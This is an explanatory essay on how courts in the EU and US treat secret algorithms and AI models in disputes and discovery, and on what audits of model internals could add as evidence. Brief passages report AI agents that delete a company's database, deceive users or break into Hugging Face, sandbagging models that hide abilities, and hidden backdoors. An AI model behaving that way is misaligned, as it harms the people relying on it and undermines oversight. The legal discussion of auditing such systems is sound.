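A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk in an automated assessment. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrets protected the rest. Yet the score it sent her showed very good credit.

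Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. A Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what this meant in practice. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

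In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the woman was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but left that for the Vienna court to decide.

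Suppose the agency told her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could correct the record if it was wrong, or argue that length of residence has little to do with paying a €10 bill. As with the European Commission's contract clauses, the easiest way to comply is to give a post-hoc explanation that requires only the model's outputs.

The words "actually applied" set a stricter standard because they require the explanation to be true. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described, it had to explain how it arrived at the real one. A regulator can check the explanation of a credit score by changing the data and running the model again. This would be harder with a language model that had read a long application and written its own reasons for refusing it, because there would be no short list of inputs to vary. A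 regulator who suspected that the written reasons were invented might want to examine the model's activations, though editing the application would still be an easier place to start.

A company cannot automatically refuse to explain a decision by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, and the Court of Justice held that such a blanket rule was incompatible with EU law. The authority or court may therefore learn more about how the system works than the applicant does, but its task under the ruling is to decide what the applicant may see, which is much narrower than auditing the model.

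### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a similar duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Regulatory requirements related to adverse action notifications* (2025), it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or missed a qualifying score. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" is specific enough if it is the true reason.

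Lenders have to take that condition literally. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) discusses a bank that refused a home loan to a non-permanent resident with strong credit and a steady income because it doubted that the income would continue. The bank asked whether it should cite "insufficient income" or "immigration status". The journal answered that the bank should cite either one only if it was the actual reason.

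The requirement to give specific reasons survived a recent revision of Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, deals with disparate impact (neutral policies that affect some groups more than others), discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs. The journal's answer, published in July, still relies on the requirement.

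A lender that uses a simple scorecard can see where an applicant lost points. With a more complex model, the principal reason for a denial may be unclear even to someone who can run the model as often as they like. For example, an applicant might have got the loan with either $10,000 more income or $5,000 less debt. An internals audit could show how the model combines income and debt, but the lender would still have to decide which to call the principal reason. Regulation B gives lenders an incentive to buy accurate explanation tools but does not require anyone to look inside the model.

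### Secret scores and due process

The US Constitution requires government bodies to follow a fair procedure, known as due process, before they take away a person's liberty or property. Judges in Wisconsin and Texas applied this requirement to scores calculated by secret methods and reached different results.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing several factors, including Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk on all three of its scales for reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, treated how COMPAS weighs its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how the tool had calculated them.

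The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected this argument. Loomis had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him, so he could check those facts and argue that others made the scores misleading. The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community, and any report containing one must warn the judge that:

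- the developer keeps the weighting secret;
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- users must keep checking its accuracy as populations change.

Only the first warning is about how COMPAS calculates its scores. Researchers can address the others by comparing scores with what offenders later did, without learning the weights. The court therefore allowed the calculation to stay secret while drawing judges' attention to gaps in the evidence of how well the scores perform. It did not decide whether COMPAS would be reliable enough for a trial, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

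A federal judge in Texas was less tolerant of secrecy. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared their students' progress on standardized tests with the state average. The software divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and the ratio determined which of five ratings the teacher received. If the standard error was 2, a teacher whose students fell 4.02 points short would have a ratio of −2.01 and be rated "well below" average, while a shortfall of 3.98 points would give a ratio of −1.99 and a rating one step higher. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

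In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct, and let their due process claim proceed. SAS, the company that calculated the scores, kept its algorithms secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' results. The judge compared the teachers to air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested.

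The teachers needed not only reasons but also a way to recalculate the score, or have someone do it for them. But the judge required only that working software had calculated the score correctly from the right data for it to count as accurate. He considered separately whether the scores measured good teaching, and the district won on that point because its policy needed only a rational basis.

He also did not order SAS to reveal anything, writing that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The case never reached a trial. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that in October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the ratings and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet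 the court's standard. A successful lawsuit over a secret model may therefore produce no audit, because the customer can stop using the model. Other vendors might open their models to win such customers, but they could also offer simpler models.

### Source code in criminal trials

The best evidence that judges will order inspection comes from criminal cases. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Some of the DNA samples did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to both items.

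TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(DNA data if Pickett contributed) ÷ P(DNA data if an unrelated person did instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means the data would be a thousand times as likely if Pickett had contributed as if he had not. To calculate the ratio, the program has to model complications such as DNA from several people, contamination, and fragments that the test failed to detect.

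Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics offered to let the defense's expert view it under supervision and take only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million penalty for breaching confidentiality. The program had about 170,000 lines, and the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading them all would take eight and a half years.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ordered access under a protective order, which keeps the material confidential. The defense would also get records of testing, bugs and changes to the program. A defendant must show a particular need for such access. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's secrets; and anything unusual about the case.

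Prosecutors pointed to 36 validation studies of TrueAllele. The court was not satisfied, partly because Perlin had written six of the seven that had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It also thought that testing the program's outputs had an inherent limit, because a likelihood ratio cannot be checked against a true value the way a breathalyzer reading can be checked against a blood sample. The court considered examining the code the closest substitute for such a check.

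The New Jersey court also had the cautionary example of New York City's own DNA program, which had passed validation studies and been used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code, reviewers found that the program silently dropped some DNA locations from its calculations, a step its published descriptions did not mention. The New Jersey court said this had led the program to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

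The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, that had affected 60 cases. This example is weaker because prosecutors replied that testing had revealed the errors before anyone examined the code, and the court accepted this. STRmix (2021), which has an interest in the matter, later disputed several statements about its software in the briefs supporting Pickett.

The court counted 18 other courts that had refused requests for independent review of TrueAllele's code. It gave these decisions little weight because many relied on Perlin's testimony, on studies he had taken part in, and on one another. The decisions therefore should not be treated as independent, but they still suggest that a defendant elsewhere would have had poor odds. New Jersey was also unusually receptive to such requests, as its highest court had earlier ordered a breathalyzer manufacturer to disclose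 its code, which turned out to contain significant errors.

### Why a neural network is harder to inspect

Reviewers could find the flaw in New York's program because source code consists of instructions that people can read. One instruction removed data whenever a sum of frequencies exceeded 0.97. The reviewers could compare it with the published method and see that it did not belong, even without knowing the correct likelihood ratio in any case.

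A language model also has source code, but that code can be correct and still reveal very little, because it mostly specifies how to combine the weights with the input. Nobody wrote the weights as instructions, and no specification lists what each should be. An expert who read 170,000 weights would not learn whether a bank's coding agent was prone to deleting files. The expert would have to infer what the model was doing from probes, features or interventions, and another expert might reach a different conclusion.

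The New Jersey court's reasoning could still help a party who wanted an internals audit. Some important questions about AI models, such as whether an agent believed it was in a simulation, also have no known true answer to check against. But the answers an interpretability method gives to such questions are just as hard to check. Pickett's lawyers wanted the code for a hearing on whether the relevant experts generally accepted the science behind TrueAllele, which was a condition for presenting its results at trial. An opponent could demand the same kind of hearing for evidence from a probe or a translated activation, and the inconsistent results in auditing experiments would make general acceptance difficult to show. *Pickett* might therefore help a party gain access to a model's weights and also help its opponent keep the resulting analysis from the jury.

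Much of what the defense requested would also help an expert examine a language model, even without any interpretability research. Pickett's expert wanted to read, run and test the program, and asked for the exact version used in the case. With equivalent access to an AI agent, an expert could repeat the disputed task hundreds of times and look for the conditions under which the agent went wrong, using records of earlier failures to decide where to start.

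Confidentiality would also limit how much such cases contributed to research. The order Pickett's lawyers proposed would have restricted the material to his own defense and sealed court filings that contained it. On those terms, the next defendant's expert might have to repeat the work. Expert witnesses would earn fees from each case, but other researchers would learn little about which methods worked.

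### The UnitedHealth case

A pending lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, shows how a judge may divide a request for information about an algorithm. The plaintiffs say the company and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny patients care after they left the hospital. The remaining case is mainly about a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. The plaintiffs allege that an algorithm decided them instead.

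In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth on March 9 to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment. UnitedHealth also had to name those developers and the members of its internal AI review board, and produce the board's records on the program. The order covers documents from as early as 2017, two years before the company began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs can see what changed. A Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the program.

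The magistrate judge refused to order disclosure of the program's source code, rules, data or underlying medical guidelines because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial*, says the order suggests that the "inner workings" of such tools may be open to disclosure. That is true of documents describing how the program works, but the plaintiffs did not get the program itself.

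The refusal makes sense given what the plaintiffs have to prove. UnitedHealth broke its promise if nH Predict replaced the physicians, even if every prediction was excellent. A flaw in the code would not show that the company broke that promise if physicians made the decisions. Emails, staff incentives and records of how often employees departed from the predictions are better evidence of whether the program replaced the physicians. The plaintiffs would have a stronger argument for seeing the program's rules if they claimed that it systematically underestimated how much care patients needed.

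The case has since moved slowly. In May the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. Later that month the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert declarations supporting a class action. In August, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defense more than a year after the deadline. None of these filings settles whether the algorithm replaced the physicians.

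### What judges are likely to demand

The rulings mainly support a right to contestable reasons for people challenging ordinary decisions about credit or benefits. The reasons must be true, which creates some demand for checking them, but for a simple model, running it with different inputs is usually enough. The Houston judge went further because a score that could end a teacher's career was impossible to verify. Even in that case, an independent recalculation would have solved the problem he identified.

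Judges seem most willing to order inspection of the mechanism when much is at stake and no other evidence can settle the point. Pickett faced a murder charge, nobody could check the likelihood ratio directly, and his expert could explain what he needed from the code. A company suing over a coding agent that deleted its database would have a weaker case for inspection, since the logs show the deletion and experts can test the agent again. Its case would be stronger if the agent behaved well in every later test and the developer claimed that the accident could not happen again.

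These rulings are few and differ in authority. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* guides courts throughout the EU, but the Houston opinion came from a single trial judge, and the Minnesota order settles only what one company must disclose in one case. Many disputes end in settlements that leave no ruling on the evidence. The due process cases apply only to governments, so a customer of a private AI company would have to rely on contract, negligence or consumer law.

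The rulings are a reasonable guide to future disputes over credit scores, benefit decisions and similar models with a limited set of inputs. They are a much weaker guide to disputes over language models and agents, for which changing one fact at a time may not produce a reliable explanation. The most informative case would involve a company explanation that predicted the model's outputs well but misdescribed its computation. A European court would then have to decide whether that explanation described the principles "actually applied". If the court decided that it did not, companies would have a legal reason to pay for evidence from inside their models.

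## Evidence used in injury and copyright lawsuits

A plaintiff seeking damages from an AI developer has to prove what the company did, what harm followed and, for many claims, what the company knew. The developer holds most of the evidence, so American plaintiffs depend on discovery to get it.

### Training data, chat logs and private messages

The copyright suits against OpenAI have produced a long record of discovery disputes. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that the company had trained GPT-4 on their books without permission. OpenAI had already handed over two datasets that allegedly contained pirated copies, and it offered part of a third, limited to documents of more than 20,000 words. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a federal judge in California ordered the company to produce the whole dataset, under a security protocol that both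 sides had to draw up. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that plaintiffs seeking a dataset only have to show that the request is "a worthwhile endeavor", not that the dataset contains infringing copies.

The largest orders are for ChatGPT conversations. News publishers and authors suing OpenAI in New York asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations the company keeps. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, then proposed to search those itself and hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' works. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million in November 2025 and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Conversations containing no copied material were still relevant to fair use, the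 defense that permits some unlicensed copying. OpenAI's proposal would also have let it decide what counted as a match.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they took place before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. That makes them better evidence of what the model had memorized than recent conversations, which show the combined behavior of the model and the filter. The plaintiffs thus learned something about the model itself without access to its weights.

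Both sides can use the logs to support their arguments. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes a brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations. That is 1.2 per million, so an expert who read a random 1,000 conversations would have had about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. But at the same rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 instances. The rate may have been higher before the filter.

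Judges have ordered OpenAI to produce private writing as well. Wang's March order covered parts of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows these cases, quotes her finding that a witness OpenAI had chosen to speak for it was not properly prepared. SDNY Blog describes an earlier ruling in which she ordered OpenAI to produce employees' direct messages on X, although OpenAI argued that California law barred it from asking employees for access. Machine Herald's *Federal Court Orders OpenAI to Produce Over 100 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2026), an article written by an AI model, says Wang also ruled that OpenAI had lost legal privilege over messages about deleting two datasets of pirated books. OpenAI had first given a reason for the deletion and then claimed that its reasons were privileged.

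Messages like these can prove things that neither the logs nor a study of the model's weights and circuits could show, such as what executives expected to happen to newspapers. Harm to the market for the original work counts against fair use, and *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes the head of ChatGPT describing AI products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work.

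None of these orders required OpenAI to hand over weights or activations. The plaintiffs needed to show what OpenAI had copied, what its models produced and how this affected the plaintiffs' business, and other evidence showed all three more directly. Stein has not yet decided whether the training was fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by November 2026 both sides had asked Stein to rule without a trial and he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

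### A refused request for source code

Debevoise notes that the court in the New York Times case let the plaintiffs examine ChatGPT's source code in a secure room with no internet connection. But plaintiffs have to explain why they need the code, and Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI failed to do so in a Texas case.

They had sued Apple and OpenAI over the agreement that put ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, alleging that it unlawfully shut out xAI's chatbot, Grok. They wanted OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok or several chatbots at once. OpenAI had already provided documents on the software interfaces that connect ChatGPT to other programs, and it offered to give up any argument that its source code made integration infeasible.

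In its *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the request. It found that the source code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and that even if the code had been relevant, producing it would have been out of proportion to the needs of the case. The magistrate judge added that a party seeking such sensitive material must first show that it tried to get the information another way.

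That last condition would be a serious obstacle for a plaintiff seeking a model's weights. Weights are at least as sensitive as source code, and the developer could reply that the plaintiff should start with the logs, the test results and experiments on the deployed model. The plaintiff would have to identify a relevant question that all of these had left open. A request to run a named probe at the developer's offices would be more likely to succeed than a request for a copy of the weights, because it would expose less.

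At least one discovery order has mentioned model weights. Disney and other studios are suing the image generator Midjourney, which sought information about the studios' own use of AI. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* describes an order requiring the studios to produce documents sufficient to show their work on image and video generators for consumers, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". Midjourney wanted evidence of industry custom to support its fair use defense, which did not require interpreting the weights.

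### Whether a model's weights contain copies

Copyright law can make the contents of a model's weights the issue in a lawsuit, whereas in most lawsuits the weights are at best evidence about something else. If the weights contain copies of protected works, storing or distributing the model may infringe copyright even if no user asks for those works. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on whether weights can infringe in this way within a week of each other in November 2025.

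GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models had learned patterns from their training data and stored no particular text. The Munich Regional Court disagreed in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. It compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' responses to simple requests and concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court held that this memorization was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed only as numerical values spread through the model, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover it. OpenAI could appeal.

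In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available there. The High Court accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible but held that it still had to be a copy. The judge found that training on Getty's photographs had changed the model's weights without storing any of the photographs in them. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

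The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concerned different kinds of model, different works and different statutes. GEMA had also shown the Munich court recognizable lyrics, while Getty argued that Stable Diffusion could be an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it, without claiming that the model stored Getty's photographs.

Even in these cases, the evidence did not have to come from inside the model. The German judges inferred what was in the weights from the outputs. A more precise test uses gray-box access. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of getting the next 50 exactly right:

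*P*(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, given everything before it. To reach 50% for the whole passage, these probabilities must average about 98.6% per token, which is very unlikely for original prose the model has not memorized. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Researchers can use this method without knowing how the model stores the text.

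Interpretability might be more useful after a ruling. Suppose a court orders a developer to remove certain lyrics from a model. The developer could edit the weights, or leave them unchanged and install an output filter that hides the lyrics. Output tests on the finished product might not distinguish the two. An auditor who could run the model without the filter would notice the difference, and could also retrain the model briefly to see whether the lyrics came back, much as researchers restored the hidden abilities of sandbagging models. Studying circuits might help the developer find what to edit, but the auditor could still judge the result by the model's outputs.

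### How plaintiffs argue chatbot injury cases

In injury cases, the plaintiff must connect a company's choices to a person's death or illness. The first prominent American case involving a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with one. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a ruling that treated a chatbot as a product as long as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot is a product. The judge decided only whether the claims could proceed, and the case settled before she ruled on their merits.

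Many more cases have followed. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 suits over ChatGPT to be handled together in San Francisco. The lawyers who requested this expected discovery to involve "terabytes" of data. They alleged that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, and that several features fostered dependence: a memory that accumulated intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery of the user's feelings, and pressure to keep talking.

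Under California law, a plaintiff can prove that a design is defective in two ways. The first is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) identifies this argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The second is to argue that the design's risks outweigh its benefits, in which case the jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer alternative was feasible, and what it would have cost.

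For this second test, the California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This gives a developer a reason to collect evidence about its own design. It could use a study of the model's internals, but it could also present trials of alternative versions.

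Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the Raines' allegation that OpenAI automatically blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, the Raines can point to the copyright block as evidence that a safer design was feasible. They can argue this without knowing anything about the model's circuits.

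Foreseeability means whether a reasonable company would have anticipated the harm. A woman suing OpenAI says ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI disputes foreseeability, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The obvious evidence on foreseeability is the gunman's conversations and any alerts they set off. Judges seem willing to order companies to disclose such records quickly. When a woman sued over an ex-boyfriend's alleged use of ChatGPT to plan threats against her, a San Francisco judge told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

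Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. A plaintiff has to show that the defect led to the harmful replies and that the replies contributed to the injury. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which parents blame their 23-year-old son's suicide on ChatGPT after it moved to the GPT-4o model. In a case like this, an expert could help show the first link by giving the same messages to the old and new models and comparing the replies. The second link depends on evidence about the person, which courts have little experience weighing in chatbot cases. According to Mondaq, as of early 2026 the court in *Raine* had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused Adam Raine's death.

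### What activations could add in the *Raine* case

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. The chat logs already give them substantial evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Yet according to the complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, OpenAI's moderation tool rated the last image he sent at 0% risk of self-harm, despite months of earlier messages on the subject.

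OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, it said Adam had shown signs of suicidal thinking long before he used ChatGPT, had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

The main questions call for different evidence:

| Question | Evidence from logs, documents and tests | What activations might add |
|---|---|---|
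| What did ChatGPT tell Adam? | The conversations | Nothing |
| Did OpenAI know about the danger? | The 377 flags, emails, results of safety tests | Results of any probes OpenAI had already run |
| Could OpenAI have made it safer? | Its blocking of copyright requests, trials of other designs | Signs that the model had registered the danger |
| Did a design choice produce the replies? | Reruns with that feature changed | Steering experiments |
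| Did the replies contribute to his death? | The conversations, medical records, testimony | Nothing |

An expert could recompute the activations, with only small numerical differences, by feeding the recorded conversation through the same version of the model, even if OpenAI had not saved them. The expert would need the exact weights, as well as the hidden instructions and stored memories that ChatGPT had at each point. If OpenAI had discarded any of these, the results would be open to challenge.

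If the expert ran a probe for suicidal danger and found a strong signal from weeks before Adam died, the Raines could argue that an inexpensive monitor connected to that signal would have ended the conversation or alerted someone. The 377 flags already support much the same argument, because OpenAI's automated system detected the danger and the dispute is largely about what the company did with that information. Activations would be more useful as evidence if the text had looked innocent and only the model's internal state had suggested a risk.

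The same analysis could help OpenAI. If the model's activations during certain replies resembled those it has when helping with a novel, the company could argue that Adam had disguised his questions as fiction. The Raines might answer that a safeguard a distressed teenager can get around so easily is itself a defect. Either side's probe would need a known error rate on conversations like these. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did badly on unfamiliar lies, so the opposing lawyer could question whether the probe was reliable here.

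To connect a design feature with the replies, an expert could rerun the conversations many times with the feature on and off. Suppose the model gives a dangerous reply in 30% of runs with its long-term memory switched on and in 2% with it off. Courts in cases about toxic chemicals often use a calculation that would fit:

probability that the feature caused the reply = 1 − *r*₀ ÷ *r*₁ = 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 93%

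*r*₀ is the rate without the feature and *r*₁ is the rate with it. Civil cases usually require proof that a claim is more likely than not, so the memory feature would easily meet that standard if the reruns were realistic. The expert would need to control the model's settings but not its activations. Steering might be useful for a behavior that no setting can turn off, such as a tendency to flatter, but an expert could also compare the model with a version that OpenAI had trained to flatter less.

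Neither method can show what would have happened to Adam if the replies had been different.

Evidence from a model's internals would be more useful to a plaintiff when the case centers on an agent's apparent deception. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for allegedly making false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also discuss "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive users, and that Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But a court would be judging the company, so whether an agent "knew" it was attacking a real system would matter mainly as evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen or prevented.

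### The European Union's new liability rules

European plaintiffs have usually had much weaker rights to an opponent's documents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive strengthens those rights for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes companies strictly liable for defects. An older AI system can come under the new rules if it is substantially modified.

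A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document from existing records. The duty to disclose covers evidence already at the company's disposal, so it would include a past audit of model internals, but it doesn't clearly oblige a developer to carry out a new one.

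The court must presume that a product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it was told to disclose;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

The directive has a further presumption for complex products. If a claimant would still face excessive difficulties in proving a defect or its causal link to the harm, but shows that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove the link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The presumption therefore relieves claimants of the need for an internals audit in a situation where they might otherwise want one.

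This shifts the incentive to produce evidence to the developer, which can rebut any of the presumptions. It might pay for a study of the model's internals showing that the model processed the claimant's request normally and that the fault lay in another company's software. It could often show the same thing by rerunning the request, but it still has a better reason to buy evidence from internals than most of the insurers and purchasers discussed earlier.

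The directive also gives manufacturers a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states can restrict this defense. Progress in interpretability would weaken it. If a published method could have found a hidden backdoor in a model, a developer that never tried the method would struggle to argue that the backdoor was undiscoverable.

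The directive covers harm to people, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property and data not used for professional purposes. The bank whose coding agent destroyed its records could not sue under the directive and would have to rely on its contract or national law.

### Machine-generated evidence in American courts

An American plaintiff who obtained an analysis of activations would still have to get it admitted as evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists accept it.

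A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to machine output offered without an expert, except output from simple scientific instruments. For example, if a lawyer presented a program's written translation of a model's activations without calling an expert to defend it, the judge would have to assess the translation by the standard for expert testimony. The federal courts' rulemaking committees published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not yet law, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

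The rule would probably make little difference to audits of model internals. These audits are so unfamiliar that a party relying on one would want an expert to explain it, and Rule 702 would then apply anyway. Either way, auditors would need published error rates and fixed procedures before courts gave their findings much weight. Plaintiffs and defendants could create some demand for research to develop these, but each wants to win a single case and has little reason to pay for a general standard.

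### When an audit becomes proof of knowledge

If an audit report describes a defect and the developer releases the model anyway, a plaintiff can use the report to show that the developer knew about the defect. This helps prove negligence and failure to warn, and can expose the developer to punitive damages.

The standard example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions, and there was evidence that managers knew of inexpensive ways to improve it. The court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. Without the tests, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to prove what Ford knew.

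AI developers' own safety work is already being used against them. The 377 flagged messages come from a system that OpenAI built to detect self-harm. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general cite OpenAI's own admissions about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Having a tool can also create legal trouble before anyone knows its results. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that news organizations have moved for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work. A company with good tools for examining its models may have to explain why it didn't use or disclose those tools.

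Internals audits carry an extra danger because their findings sound incriminating. In a behavioral report, researchers might write that an agent deleted files in 3 of 1,000 trials. In a report on activations, they might write that the agent "knew" it was breaking an instruction, when they meant only that a feature associated with rule-breaking was active. Jurors may give the word its ordinary meaning. A careful auditor would avoid such language, but the researchers' emails could also be open to discovery.

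The danger has limits. Ignorance of a defect is a poor defense to a negligence claim if a reasonable developer would have looked for it, and the California plaintiffs already allege inadequate testing. A company that finds a defect and repairs it before release can also make a good case for itself. If the repair comes after an accident, federal Rule 407 generally prevents plaintiffs from using it to prove that the product was defective. A company is in the worst position if it documents a defect and then does nothing about it.

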